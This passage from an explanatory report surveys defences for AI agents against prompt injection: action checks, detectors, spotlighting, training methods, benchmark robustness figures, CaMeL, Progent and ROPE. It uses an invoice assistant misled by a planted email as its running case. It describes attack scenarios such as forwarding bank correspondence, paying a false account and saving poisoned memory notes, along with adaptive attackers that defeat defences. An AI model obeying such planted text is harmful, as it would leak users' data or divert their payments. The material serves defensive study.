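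Ball and colleagues imagine a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from its safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Models use random numbers to vary their wording, but this one uses a disguised puzzle instead, with a message locked inside. They define an answer as harmful if the locked message is harmful. To any filter that can't solve the puzzle in time, the model's answers are indistinguishable from those of a harmless model.

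The proof is valid if time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely assume. But it also assumes a model built to hide messages and harm that becomes visible only after a very long computation. Neither condition holds in the invoice example. The attacker didn't build the firm's model, and anyone who saw the forwarded bank correspondence would recognise the harm at once. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind cases such as a complex business plan whose harmful consequences appear only when someone carries it out.

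They nevertheless conclude that safety "cannot be achieved" by filters outside the model. That follows if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model and kind of harm, but a filter for a known model and a specific harm may still perform well.

Their result about input filters depends on the more practical assumption that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that this is realistic because developers want filters to be small and quick. A related proof, described in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), holds that for any fixed set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it, but the proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt.

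These proofs concern whether a check can give the right answer, not when it runs. Even a filter that made no mistakes would still check the invoice assistant's message after the payment.

### Checking the tool call instead

A model's output can include proposed tool calls, and a check on those calls comes in time if the software waits for the result before carrying them out. The timing argument applies only to output filters in the narrow sense, which check the finished answer. Vendors don't always make this distinction, so a firm that buys an output filter should ask whether it checks a payment request before or after the payment. A product that checks the request first, and can stop it, is an action check.

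Amer and colleagues make a similar distinction between guards, which examine a text before anyone uses it, and monitors, which watch a program's actions and can stop each one. No guard can determine for every possible program whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor only has to check whether the next action is a deletion. An exact monitor exists whenever an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden, and the rule "pay only accounts on the approved list" meets that condition.

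Lan and colleagues tested a check of this kind, a rule that allowed the agent to contact only approved web domains. In all 30 runs, the agent tried to send the secret and the rule blocked it. When they added a security warning to the system prompt instead, two-thirds of attacks still succeeded. The rule's test was easy because the researchers had chosen an attacker's address that was plainly not on the approved list. But the rule worked even though the model was completely fooled, and no filter on the final answer could have blocked those attempts.

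Cartagena and Teixeira also ran their tests with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal information from tool results. Leaks fell for all six models. The models attempted forbidden calls as often as before, so the protection came from the software, and any forbidden call it didn't cover would have gone through.

An action check can only enforce rules that someone has written, and only on actions visible to it. In the invoice timeline, a rule against forwarding bank correspondence to outsiders would stop step 3, and a comparison with the approved-supplier list would stop step 4. But if the attacker had changed the list, the payment would pass. A check that evaluates each call separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which individually harmless calls added up to a harmful sequence more than 90% of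 the time.

Saving the note in step 5 is the hardest of the three actions to check, because a rule that forbids such notes would also stop the assistant from learning about real changes.

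## Detecting attacks in the input and training models to resist them

Before the invoice assistant requests any payment, a developer can scan the print shop's email for planted instructions, mark it as outside material, or rely on a model trained to ignore such instructions. All three defences work mainly against planted instructions and do much less against false information.

### Scanning text before the model reads it

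An injection detector is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. In an agent, it works like this:

1. The application fetches a tool result, such as the print shop's email, and holds it back from the main model.
2. The detector reads the text and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the text looks more like an attack.
3. The application compares the score with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
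4. If the score is above the threshold, the application removes the text, adds a warning or asks a person. Otherwise it passes the text on.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. Some detectors use a different test. DataSentinel, for example, gives a separate model a simple instruction followed by the suspect text. If the model fails to carry out the instruction, the text has probably diverted it, so DataSentinel raises an alarm.

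*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using five kinds of pre-written attack and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time with no defence, 23.4% with DataSentinel, 10.3% with PromptGuard and 3.3% with PIGuard. PromptGuard stopped every attack of two kinds, but 31.2% of a third kind still succeeded, compared with 41.9% with no defence.

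The detectors also hindered the agent's work. Under attack, the agent completed 44.5% of its users' tasks without a detector, but only 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with PromptGuard, probably because these detectors discard the whole tool result when they flag it. The invoice assistant would lose the invoice along with the planted sentence. DataSentinel raised the average time for an office task from 4.4 to 43.8 seconds.

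### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare, so even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Let $q$ be the share of texts that contain an attack, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless texts that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,q}{d\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

On the memory attacks in MPBench, PromptArmor caught 67.67% of attacks overall and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, a million texts would contain 100 attacks, and a detector with those rates would catch about 68 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless texts, so only 68 of its 10,067 alarms, or about 0.7%, would be real.

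If the small firm receives 200 emails a day, it gets one attack every 50 days and two false alarms a day. The office manager would have to check about 148 false alarms for each real alarm, and would probably stop checking long before reaching a real one.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are where the detector is used. If one text in 100 were an attack, as might happen in a mailbox that criminals have targeted, 41% of the alarms would be real. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, about 8 injected pages per million, only about one alarm in 1,850 would be real. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless text in 15,000 for half the alarms to be real. Raising the detection threshold would bring the detector closer to that rate, but the detector would also miss more attacks.

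A detector like this can still be useful if false alarms do little harm. An application that deletes whatever the detector flags would lose about 10,000 harmless texts to stop 68 attacks. It could instead send flagged texts to a slower, more accurate check, which would have to read only 1% of the traffic. The 32 attacks the detector missed would get through either way.

### Marking untrusted text

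Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues described in 2024, marks all text that comes from outside the application, so the application doesn't have to decide which texts are attacks. The system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as material to read and never as instructions. The application can put an unusual boundary at each end of the document, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the text so that it no longer looks like ordinary sentences. Encoding requires a model capable enough to decode the text.

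Spotlighting produces no false alarms and adds almost no overhead. But the mark and the instruction to respect it are just more text in the same sequence. The rotation that Zverev and colleagues applied to data tokens is a stronger mark because it isn't part of the text.

In tests by He and colleagues, spotlighting reduced average attack success from 33.3% to 29.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 11.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced it further, to 17.1% and 6.6%. Larger models may follow spotlighting's marks more reliably than these two, though the method barely helped five larger models against task tampering.

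### Training a model to rank its sources

A mark helps more if the model has learned what it means. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy. They created examples that teach the model to follow an instruction from a lower-ranked source, such as a user or a web page, only if it is compatible with what the higher-ranked source wants. If the two conflict, the model learns to respond as if the lower-ranked instruction were not there.

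StruQ, which its developers presented in 2025, has two parts. The application puts the user's instruction $s$ and the outside data in separate fields, with reserved tokens as boundaries, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary. The developer then trains the model on data $\tilde{x}$ that contains a planted instruction. The training minimises

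$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid s, \tilde{x})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a response and $y^{+}$ is the right response to the user. In the invoice example, $y^{+}$ pays the print shop and ignores the sentence about the bank correspondence.

SecAlign, a related method from the same year, adds the wrong response $y^{-}$, in which the assistant forwards the correspondence. It minimises

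$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid s, \tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^{+} \mid s, \tilde{x})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid s, \tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^{-} \mid s, \tilde{x})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training pushes. StruQ only makes the right response more likely, while SecAlign widens the gap in likelihood between the right response and the wrong one.

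Training of this kind works very well on attacks written in advance. On Llama 3.1 8B, a later version called Meta-SecAlign cut their average success rate from 13.5% to 0.8%. But He and colleagues also used two automated attackers that rewrote the planted text after seeing what the agent did, with about 250 attempts per task. Against the stronger attacker, Meta-SecAlign reduced the rate only from 17.5% to 12.5%. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 40.2% to 29.9%. The same attacker succeeded on 92.5% of tasks against gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI had trained that model on an instruction hierarchy.

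Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that did well on fixed tests. A low attack success rate therefore means little without knowing whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

### How the leading models compare

Gray Swan built the benchmark that several developers now share, using new scenarios, after the public competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

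Other developers' models did much worse on the same attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude.

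OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from a larger set of 1,810 attacks, which seems to be harder, since Sol's rate on the smaller set was 20.0%. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Scaling Astra's rate down in the same proportion as Sol's gives about 6%, but the added attacks may not have affected both models equally.

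Astra improved partly because OpenAI trained it on attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so they may measure resistance to its attacks better than resistance to attacks in general. Direct injection is now easier to resist than indirect injection, with Astra resisting 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranked instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same difference in the previous generation.

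In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, a record Opus 5 had previously held. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a further upgrade to Mythos in November.

### Why repeated attempts add less than expected

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

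$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.002$ and $k = 15$, the formula gives about 3.0%, which is 1.5 times the 2.0% in the test. It also overestimates the other published rates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
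| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

For Opus 5, rounding could explain most of the difference. A true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and predict 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the larger gaps in the table.

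The main reason is that $p$ varies from one scenario to another. Successes are concentrated in the weak scenarios, where a second success doesn't count, while nearly all attacks fail in the others. Suppose no attack succeeded in 27 of the 28 scenarios and 5.6% succeeded in the last one. The average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15 attempts, close to what Anthropic measured. It also observed such clustering in a separate test of agents that operate a computer's screen, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario.

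An average across scenarios is therefore a poor guide to a particular firm's risk. If the invoice assistant's job resembles one of the strong scenarios, repeated attempts barely help an attacker, but if it resembles a weak one, a few more emails may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tested three kinds of agent against stronger attackers. The attacks on coding and computer-use agents came from Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks through repeated attempts. Shade refined them against earlier models for the coding test, and directly on the test cases for computer use. Professional testers supplied the attacks for browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one success.

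| Model | Coding (200 attempts each) | Computer use (200 attempts each) | Browser (10 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

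None of the four models is the safest in every setting. Mythos 5 resists attacks well in coding but poorly in the browser, where Sonnet 5 does best. Extended reasoning doesn't help consistently either. When Opus 4.8 ran without it, attacks succeeded more often in coding (17.44%) but less often in the browser (17.8%). A firm that picks a model by one overall score could choose one that is weak in the setting where it will be used.

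The coding column also shows how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, yet Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts at each. Few outsiders could try 200 times unnoticed, and Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target system so well. Adding a detector that inspects tool results cut the success rate to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios to four.

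### Whether browser injection is "solved"

No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result, but makes clear that it holds only with auto mode. Auto mode combines the detector on incoming text with a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

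The headline overstates the model's contribution. Auto mode also reduced the number of broken scenarios from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8, so the safeguards around the model evidently prevented most of the breaks. Anthropic does not report with these results how often auto mode blocked something legitimate, which a firm would need to know before relying on it.

Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out failures. If about 2.3% of the situations a browser agent might meet were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. Anthropic instead selected scenarios to make sure the agent would see the attacks, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing but not more varied.

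These tests often lack variety. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine ways in which prompt injections differ and finds that most of nine existing benchmarks cover only a small part of the possibilities. Tests can also become too easy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have retired older injection tests because their recent models had reached the top of the scale. Conversely, a harder test can make a newer model look less secure than an older one. Anthropic had earlier measured an 8.0% success rate for browser attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards, but on the current test 31.5% succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8, probably because the attacks had improved more than the model.

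The best evidence would come from people who attack the finished product for money over many months. Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty for that purpose when Opus 5 came out. The security writer Bruce Schneier is more cautious than The Decoder's headline. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he writes that prevention is impossible in general but that developers "are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The results support his second claim. With no safeguards on either model, the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11 in one generation, which is a large improvement but not a solution.

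### When more training attacks give less protection

Developers use automated attackers to generate the attacks for this training, because people can't write enough by hand. One model writes attacks and learns from those that succeed. Software collects the successful attacks, and the developer trains the agent to resist them. An attacker that succeeds more often produces a larger collection, so one might expect training on it to make the agent safer.

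He and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two such attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 training tasks on Qwen3-4B, about twice as many as RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained two models on each collection of attacks, using both supervised training, which has the agent copy recorded correct behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes it achieves itself. The table gives the number of training attacks and, after the arrow, the highest success rate among three unfamiliar attacks on the trained agent. The last column covers the researchers' own remedy, PIPETTE, which uses only the attack collection and the same two training methods.

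| Agent and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 → 27.5% | 7,132 → 47.5% | 8,299 → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 → 15.0% | 7,132 → 12.5% | 8,299 → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 1,671 → 25.0% | 1,783 → 27.5% | 2,112 → 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 1,671 → 15.0% | 1,783 → 20.0% | 2,112 → 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four set-ups. The test had only 40 tasks, so each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The two differences on Llama are one task and two tasks, and only the first row shows a large gap. The results are good evidence that a larger collection isn't reliably better, though they only weakly support the claim that it is usually worse.

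The researchers' explanation is that once an attacking model finds a strategy that works, it keeps earning rewards by rewording that strategy for task after task. To check this, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack and combined the descriptions into a list. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20, and the score for PISmith stopped rising early.

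PIPETTE gives the attacking model an extra reward for successful attacks that the list doesn't yet explain. Its score reached about 0.60, and its attacks produced the safest agent in all four set-ups. Its collections of attacks were also the largest, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement.

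PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward of

$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if it completes the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that obeys the attacker gets zero, and so does one that panics and refuses to do anything. The score doesn't show which mistake it made, so training can produce an agent that gives up too easily. PIPETTE therefore adds a score for each token $y_j$ that the agent produces:

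$$r(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^{+}, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^{-}, y_{<j})}$$

$H$ is the context with the planted text in it. The note $z^{+}$ instructs the model to ignore that text, and $z^{-}$ instructs it to obey. A positive score means that the token is more likely when the model is given $z^{+}$. The developer can write these notes during training because the developer knows where the attack is. The finished agent works without the notes.

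The full method was effective against the two automated attackers that rewrite their text. The rates below list the weaker attacker first.

| Model | Without PIPETTE | Earlier defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5%, 17.5% | Meta-SecAlign: 2.5%, 12.5% | 0%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0%, 70.0% | SecOPD: 15.0%, 30.0% | 2.5%, 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0%, 92.5% | Instruction hierarchy, already built in | 5.0%, 10.0% |

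On ordinary tasks with no attack, the agents' completion rate stayed within about three percentage points of the original on all four models and rose slightly on two. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed fewer of its users' tasks than before, 87.5–90% instead of 97.5%.

These attackers were fairly weak. They ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, stopped after about 250 attempts per task, and had no instructions aimed specifically at PIPETTE. The training and test benchmarks also share many tools. He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often, and that a single round of training can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent.

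*SecPO* (2026), which presents another training method, reports a tenfold drop in the success of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That is still cheap for an attacker seeking a €480 payment, although the average leaves out attacks that never worked. Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task.

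PIPETTE trains agents to make two checks before acting: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect the task, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. Outside text may supply details for an authorised goal but may not add a new one. An instruction to forward the bank correspondence should fail both checks. However, the print shop's email can pass both if it only gives a false account number for an invoice that the office manager has asked the assistant to pay.

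## Limiting what a misled model can do

If the print shop's email gets past every detector and convinces the model, the harm depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. Coker reports that OWASP's August 2026 top ten advises developers to assume that planted text will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict both what the model may do and what its output may reach. OWASP calls this the most effective approach to prompt injection. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken on the Agent Control Standard, which covers how to enforce such limits while an agent is running.

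### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For agents, OWASP advises developers to minimise the number of tools and each tool's functions and permissions.

The invoice assistant can forward any message to any address, but its job only requires sending paid invoices to the bookkeeper. A developer could replace the general forwarding tool with one that has the bookkeeper's address built in. An instruction to forward the bank correspondence to an outsider would then fail even if the model tried to obey it. Broader restrictions can miss this kind of leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox permitting email also permits a plausible-looking message containing sensitive data.

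*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read planted text, find something private and send it to the attacker. The invoice assistant has all three, because its mailbox contains both private mail and strangers' messages, and it can forward either. GitHub's official MCP server also combined them, since it could read public bug reports and private code, and publish changes. Users can create the combination by connecting tools from several makers, and no single vendor can prevent this. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

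The trifecta is about stolen data, but a false account number can divert a payment without any leak. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes Tim Kellogg's broader rule that an agent may have at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. The invoice assistant needs all three to pay a bill that arrives by email.

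A developer could divide the job between two agents. One would read the email and pass on only fields of fixed types, such as an amount and a date, and the other would make the payment. Red Hat reports that this kind of separation drastically reduces attacks in benchmarks, but that agents sometimes complete fewer tasks because the fixed fields leave out context. The separation also doesn't block a false account number, because it fits the field as well as a real one.

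### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, also separates reading from acting, and it records where each value came from. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker. CaMeL's record of sources is meant to prevent this.

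For the print shop's invoice, the privileged model might write a plan like this:

```
supplier = look_up_supplier("print shop")
email    = latest_email(sender=supplier.address)
amount   = quarantined_model("How much is due?", email, Number)
pay_invoice(account=supplier.account, amount=amount)
forward_email(email, to=bookkeeper)
```

CaMeL would handle the request in six steps:

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the office manager's request, before anyone has opened the email. It never sees the email's contents.
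2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. It looks up the supplier and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. The amount keeps the email's label because it was extracted from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that someone has written for that tool. The rule examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. An application can also ask the user about doubtful cases.
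6. If the rules allow it, the interpreter pays the invoice and forwards the copy.

The sentence about the bank correspondence now has no effect, because the model that reads it has no tools and the plan has no step that forwards such mail. The false notice of a new account fails too, because the plan takes the account number from the supplier list. The assistant doesn't save a false note either, since the plan doesn't include saving a note.

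*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows the same protection in a small worked example. The plan had fixed the subject and body of an outgoing message, so planted text could not change them. The recipient's address came from an untrusted email, so it kept an untrusted label that a rule could check.

CaMeL would still pay the wrong account if the attacker had edited the supplier list and the rules trusted that list. It might also overpay if the email asked for €980 instead of €480, because the quarantined model would return 980, a valid number below the firm's €1,000 limit. Poisoned memory is also a danger if the application includes saved notes in the privileged model's instructions, because CaMeL trusts those instructions. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL's designers also acknowledge some remaining side channels, which are indirect leaks through things an outsider can observe,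 such as whether a program took a particular step.

A stricter rule would stop some of these errors but also block legitimate tasks. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) examine CaMeL's rule for payments in AgentDojo, under which only the user can supply the recipient. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the payee's details are in the bill. Yet the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so a false price on a web page could make the agent pay too much.

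### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as before, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). CaMeL was much less useful in later benchmarks. In the task-tampering tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, it blocked most of the legitimate work. In *ROPE* (2026), Ma, Xiao and colleagues ran it with four models on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in code hosting, shopping and daily life. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed no tasks.

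Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, while AgentDyn's tasks are designed to require this. Missing information can't explain all of CaMeL's failures on AgentDyn, because 22 of the 60 requests specify the action and every detail. CaMeL's fixed plan probably caused many of the failures that missing information doesn't explain.

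CaMeL also can't write a new plan when a rule refuses a step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, address this by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software works out every route the plan could take and tests each one against rules about the order of events. One rule for a security team's agent is

$$\text{Always}(\text{isolated}(\textit{host}) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(\textit{host}, \text{isolation}))$$

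meaning that the agent must never cut a computer off from the network without approval. If a route breaks the rule, the software describes the problem to the planning model, which tries again. This avoids starting a long job that is bound to fail at the last step. It doesn't help with problems that appear only once the job is under way.

### When a plan has to change during the task

Xiang and colleagues say such problems are common. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address. If the agent's plan is fixed, it repeats the failed request. In another, a coding agent has to fix failing tests but can't know what to change until it has read the error log.

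A planner could prepare for a few likely errors, but it can't list them all. An attacker who controls the service's reply might also be able to choose which prepared branch the agent takes. Permissions have to change along with plans, because the files needed to investigate a crash may not be clear until the agent is halfway through.

However, if outside text can change the plan, planted text can too. Xiang and colleagues recommend fixed rules wherever those are enough. Where a decision needs judgement, they would let a model assess the proposed change, but show it only a structured description, not the raw email or web page. They concede that this can't give a complete guarantee. They aim to defeat crude attacks and make others harder to carry out.

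They offer arguments and examples but no experiment. Their approach should work well against planted commands, since the judging model never reads the attacker's wording. It should work less well against false facts, because a proposed payment to a new account for the print shop looks the same whether or not the shop has changed banks.

### Progent and changing permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose its own steps but checks its tool calls against a policy, which is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows.

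A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes an update after each tool result. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

so that the update grants nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes this comparison. Any update that adds permissions needs approval. If the print shop's email persuaded the policy-writing model to allow forwarding to an outside address, Progent would detect the new permission and wait.

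With GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained almost as useful on both. In those tests Progent approved every new permission automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the low rates came from the policies the model wrote, not from the guarantee about new permissions. The tests also used fixed attacks, and Xiang and colleagues warn that a model that reads raw tool results while updating a policy is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it.

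The guarantee also covers only new permissions, not whether the agent uses existing ones correctly. If the first policy allows payments to any account, the agent can pay a false account number without a new permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's written answers.

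Developers can build a check like this into the agent with a few lines of code, or users can route the agent's traffic through a separate program. The separate program is easier to add to a finished product, but it can't monitor tools built into the agent.

### ROPE and the origin of each value

ROPE, from August 2026, checks where the important details of a tool call came from. Its developers first list every tool that can change something or send data out, along with the arguments that could cause harm, such as a payee. The list includes tools that open web addresses, because an address can carry data out.

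For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account facts, but no emails or web pages. It decides which kinds of source may supply each of those arguments. There are three kinds of trusted source: the user's own request and identity, a verified sender the user has named, and the user's protected records, such as past transactions. When the agent proposes a call to tool $f$, ordinary software checks each sensitive argument $p$ and allows the call only if

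$$x_p \in \text{Adm}_t(\pi_r(f,p)) \quad \text{for every sensitive } p$$

Here $x_p$ is the proposed value, $\pi_r(f,p)$ is the rule for that argument given the request $r$, and $\text{Adm}_t$ is the set of values the rule accepts at step $t$. For most rules, the value must appear in full in text from an accepted source. The rules stay fixed during the task, but they accept more values as the agent reads more trusted text, so the agent can change its plan under the same rules.

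The table gives results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini as the agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |

On AgentDojo, where requests specify more of the task, Progent and DRIFT were roughly as good as ROPE. ROPE did better on AgentDyn because requests there delegate more of the details. An automated attacker that revised its text barely changed ROPE's results, but raised the success rate of attacks on DRIFT to 7.4%. The attacker had only six rounds of revision, so one with more rounds might do better. Three of ROPE's designers also helped to build AgentDyn, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

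Across both benchmarks, 51 of the fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left the agent to get a sensitive detail from a source that an attacker could write to.

ROPE also refused some legitimate requests. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it could not distinguish that number from one planted by an attacker. Such refusals occurred in 83 of the 411 test runs without an attack.

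For the invoice assistant, the result depends on which source the router accepts for the payee. If the payee must come from the firm's protected records, ROPE refuses the new account in the email. If the router accepts details from the print shop as a named sender, the new account passes, provided the email really came from the shop's address. The outside address for the bank correspondence could pass under a similar rule. ROPE protects against a stranger posing as the print shop, but not against a dishonest print shop or someone who has taken over its mailbox.

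### Limits on what an agent remembers

Checks on a model's actions protect its memory only if they cover saving and loading notes. Torres and colleagues observe that earlier work on deciding what to save aimed for usefulness rather than security.

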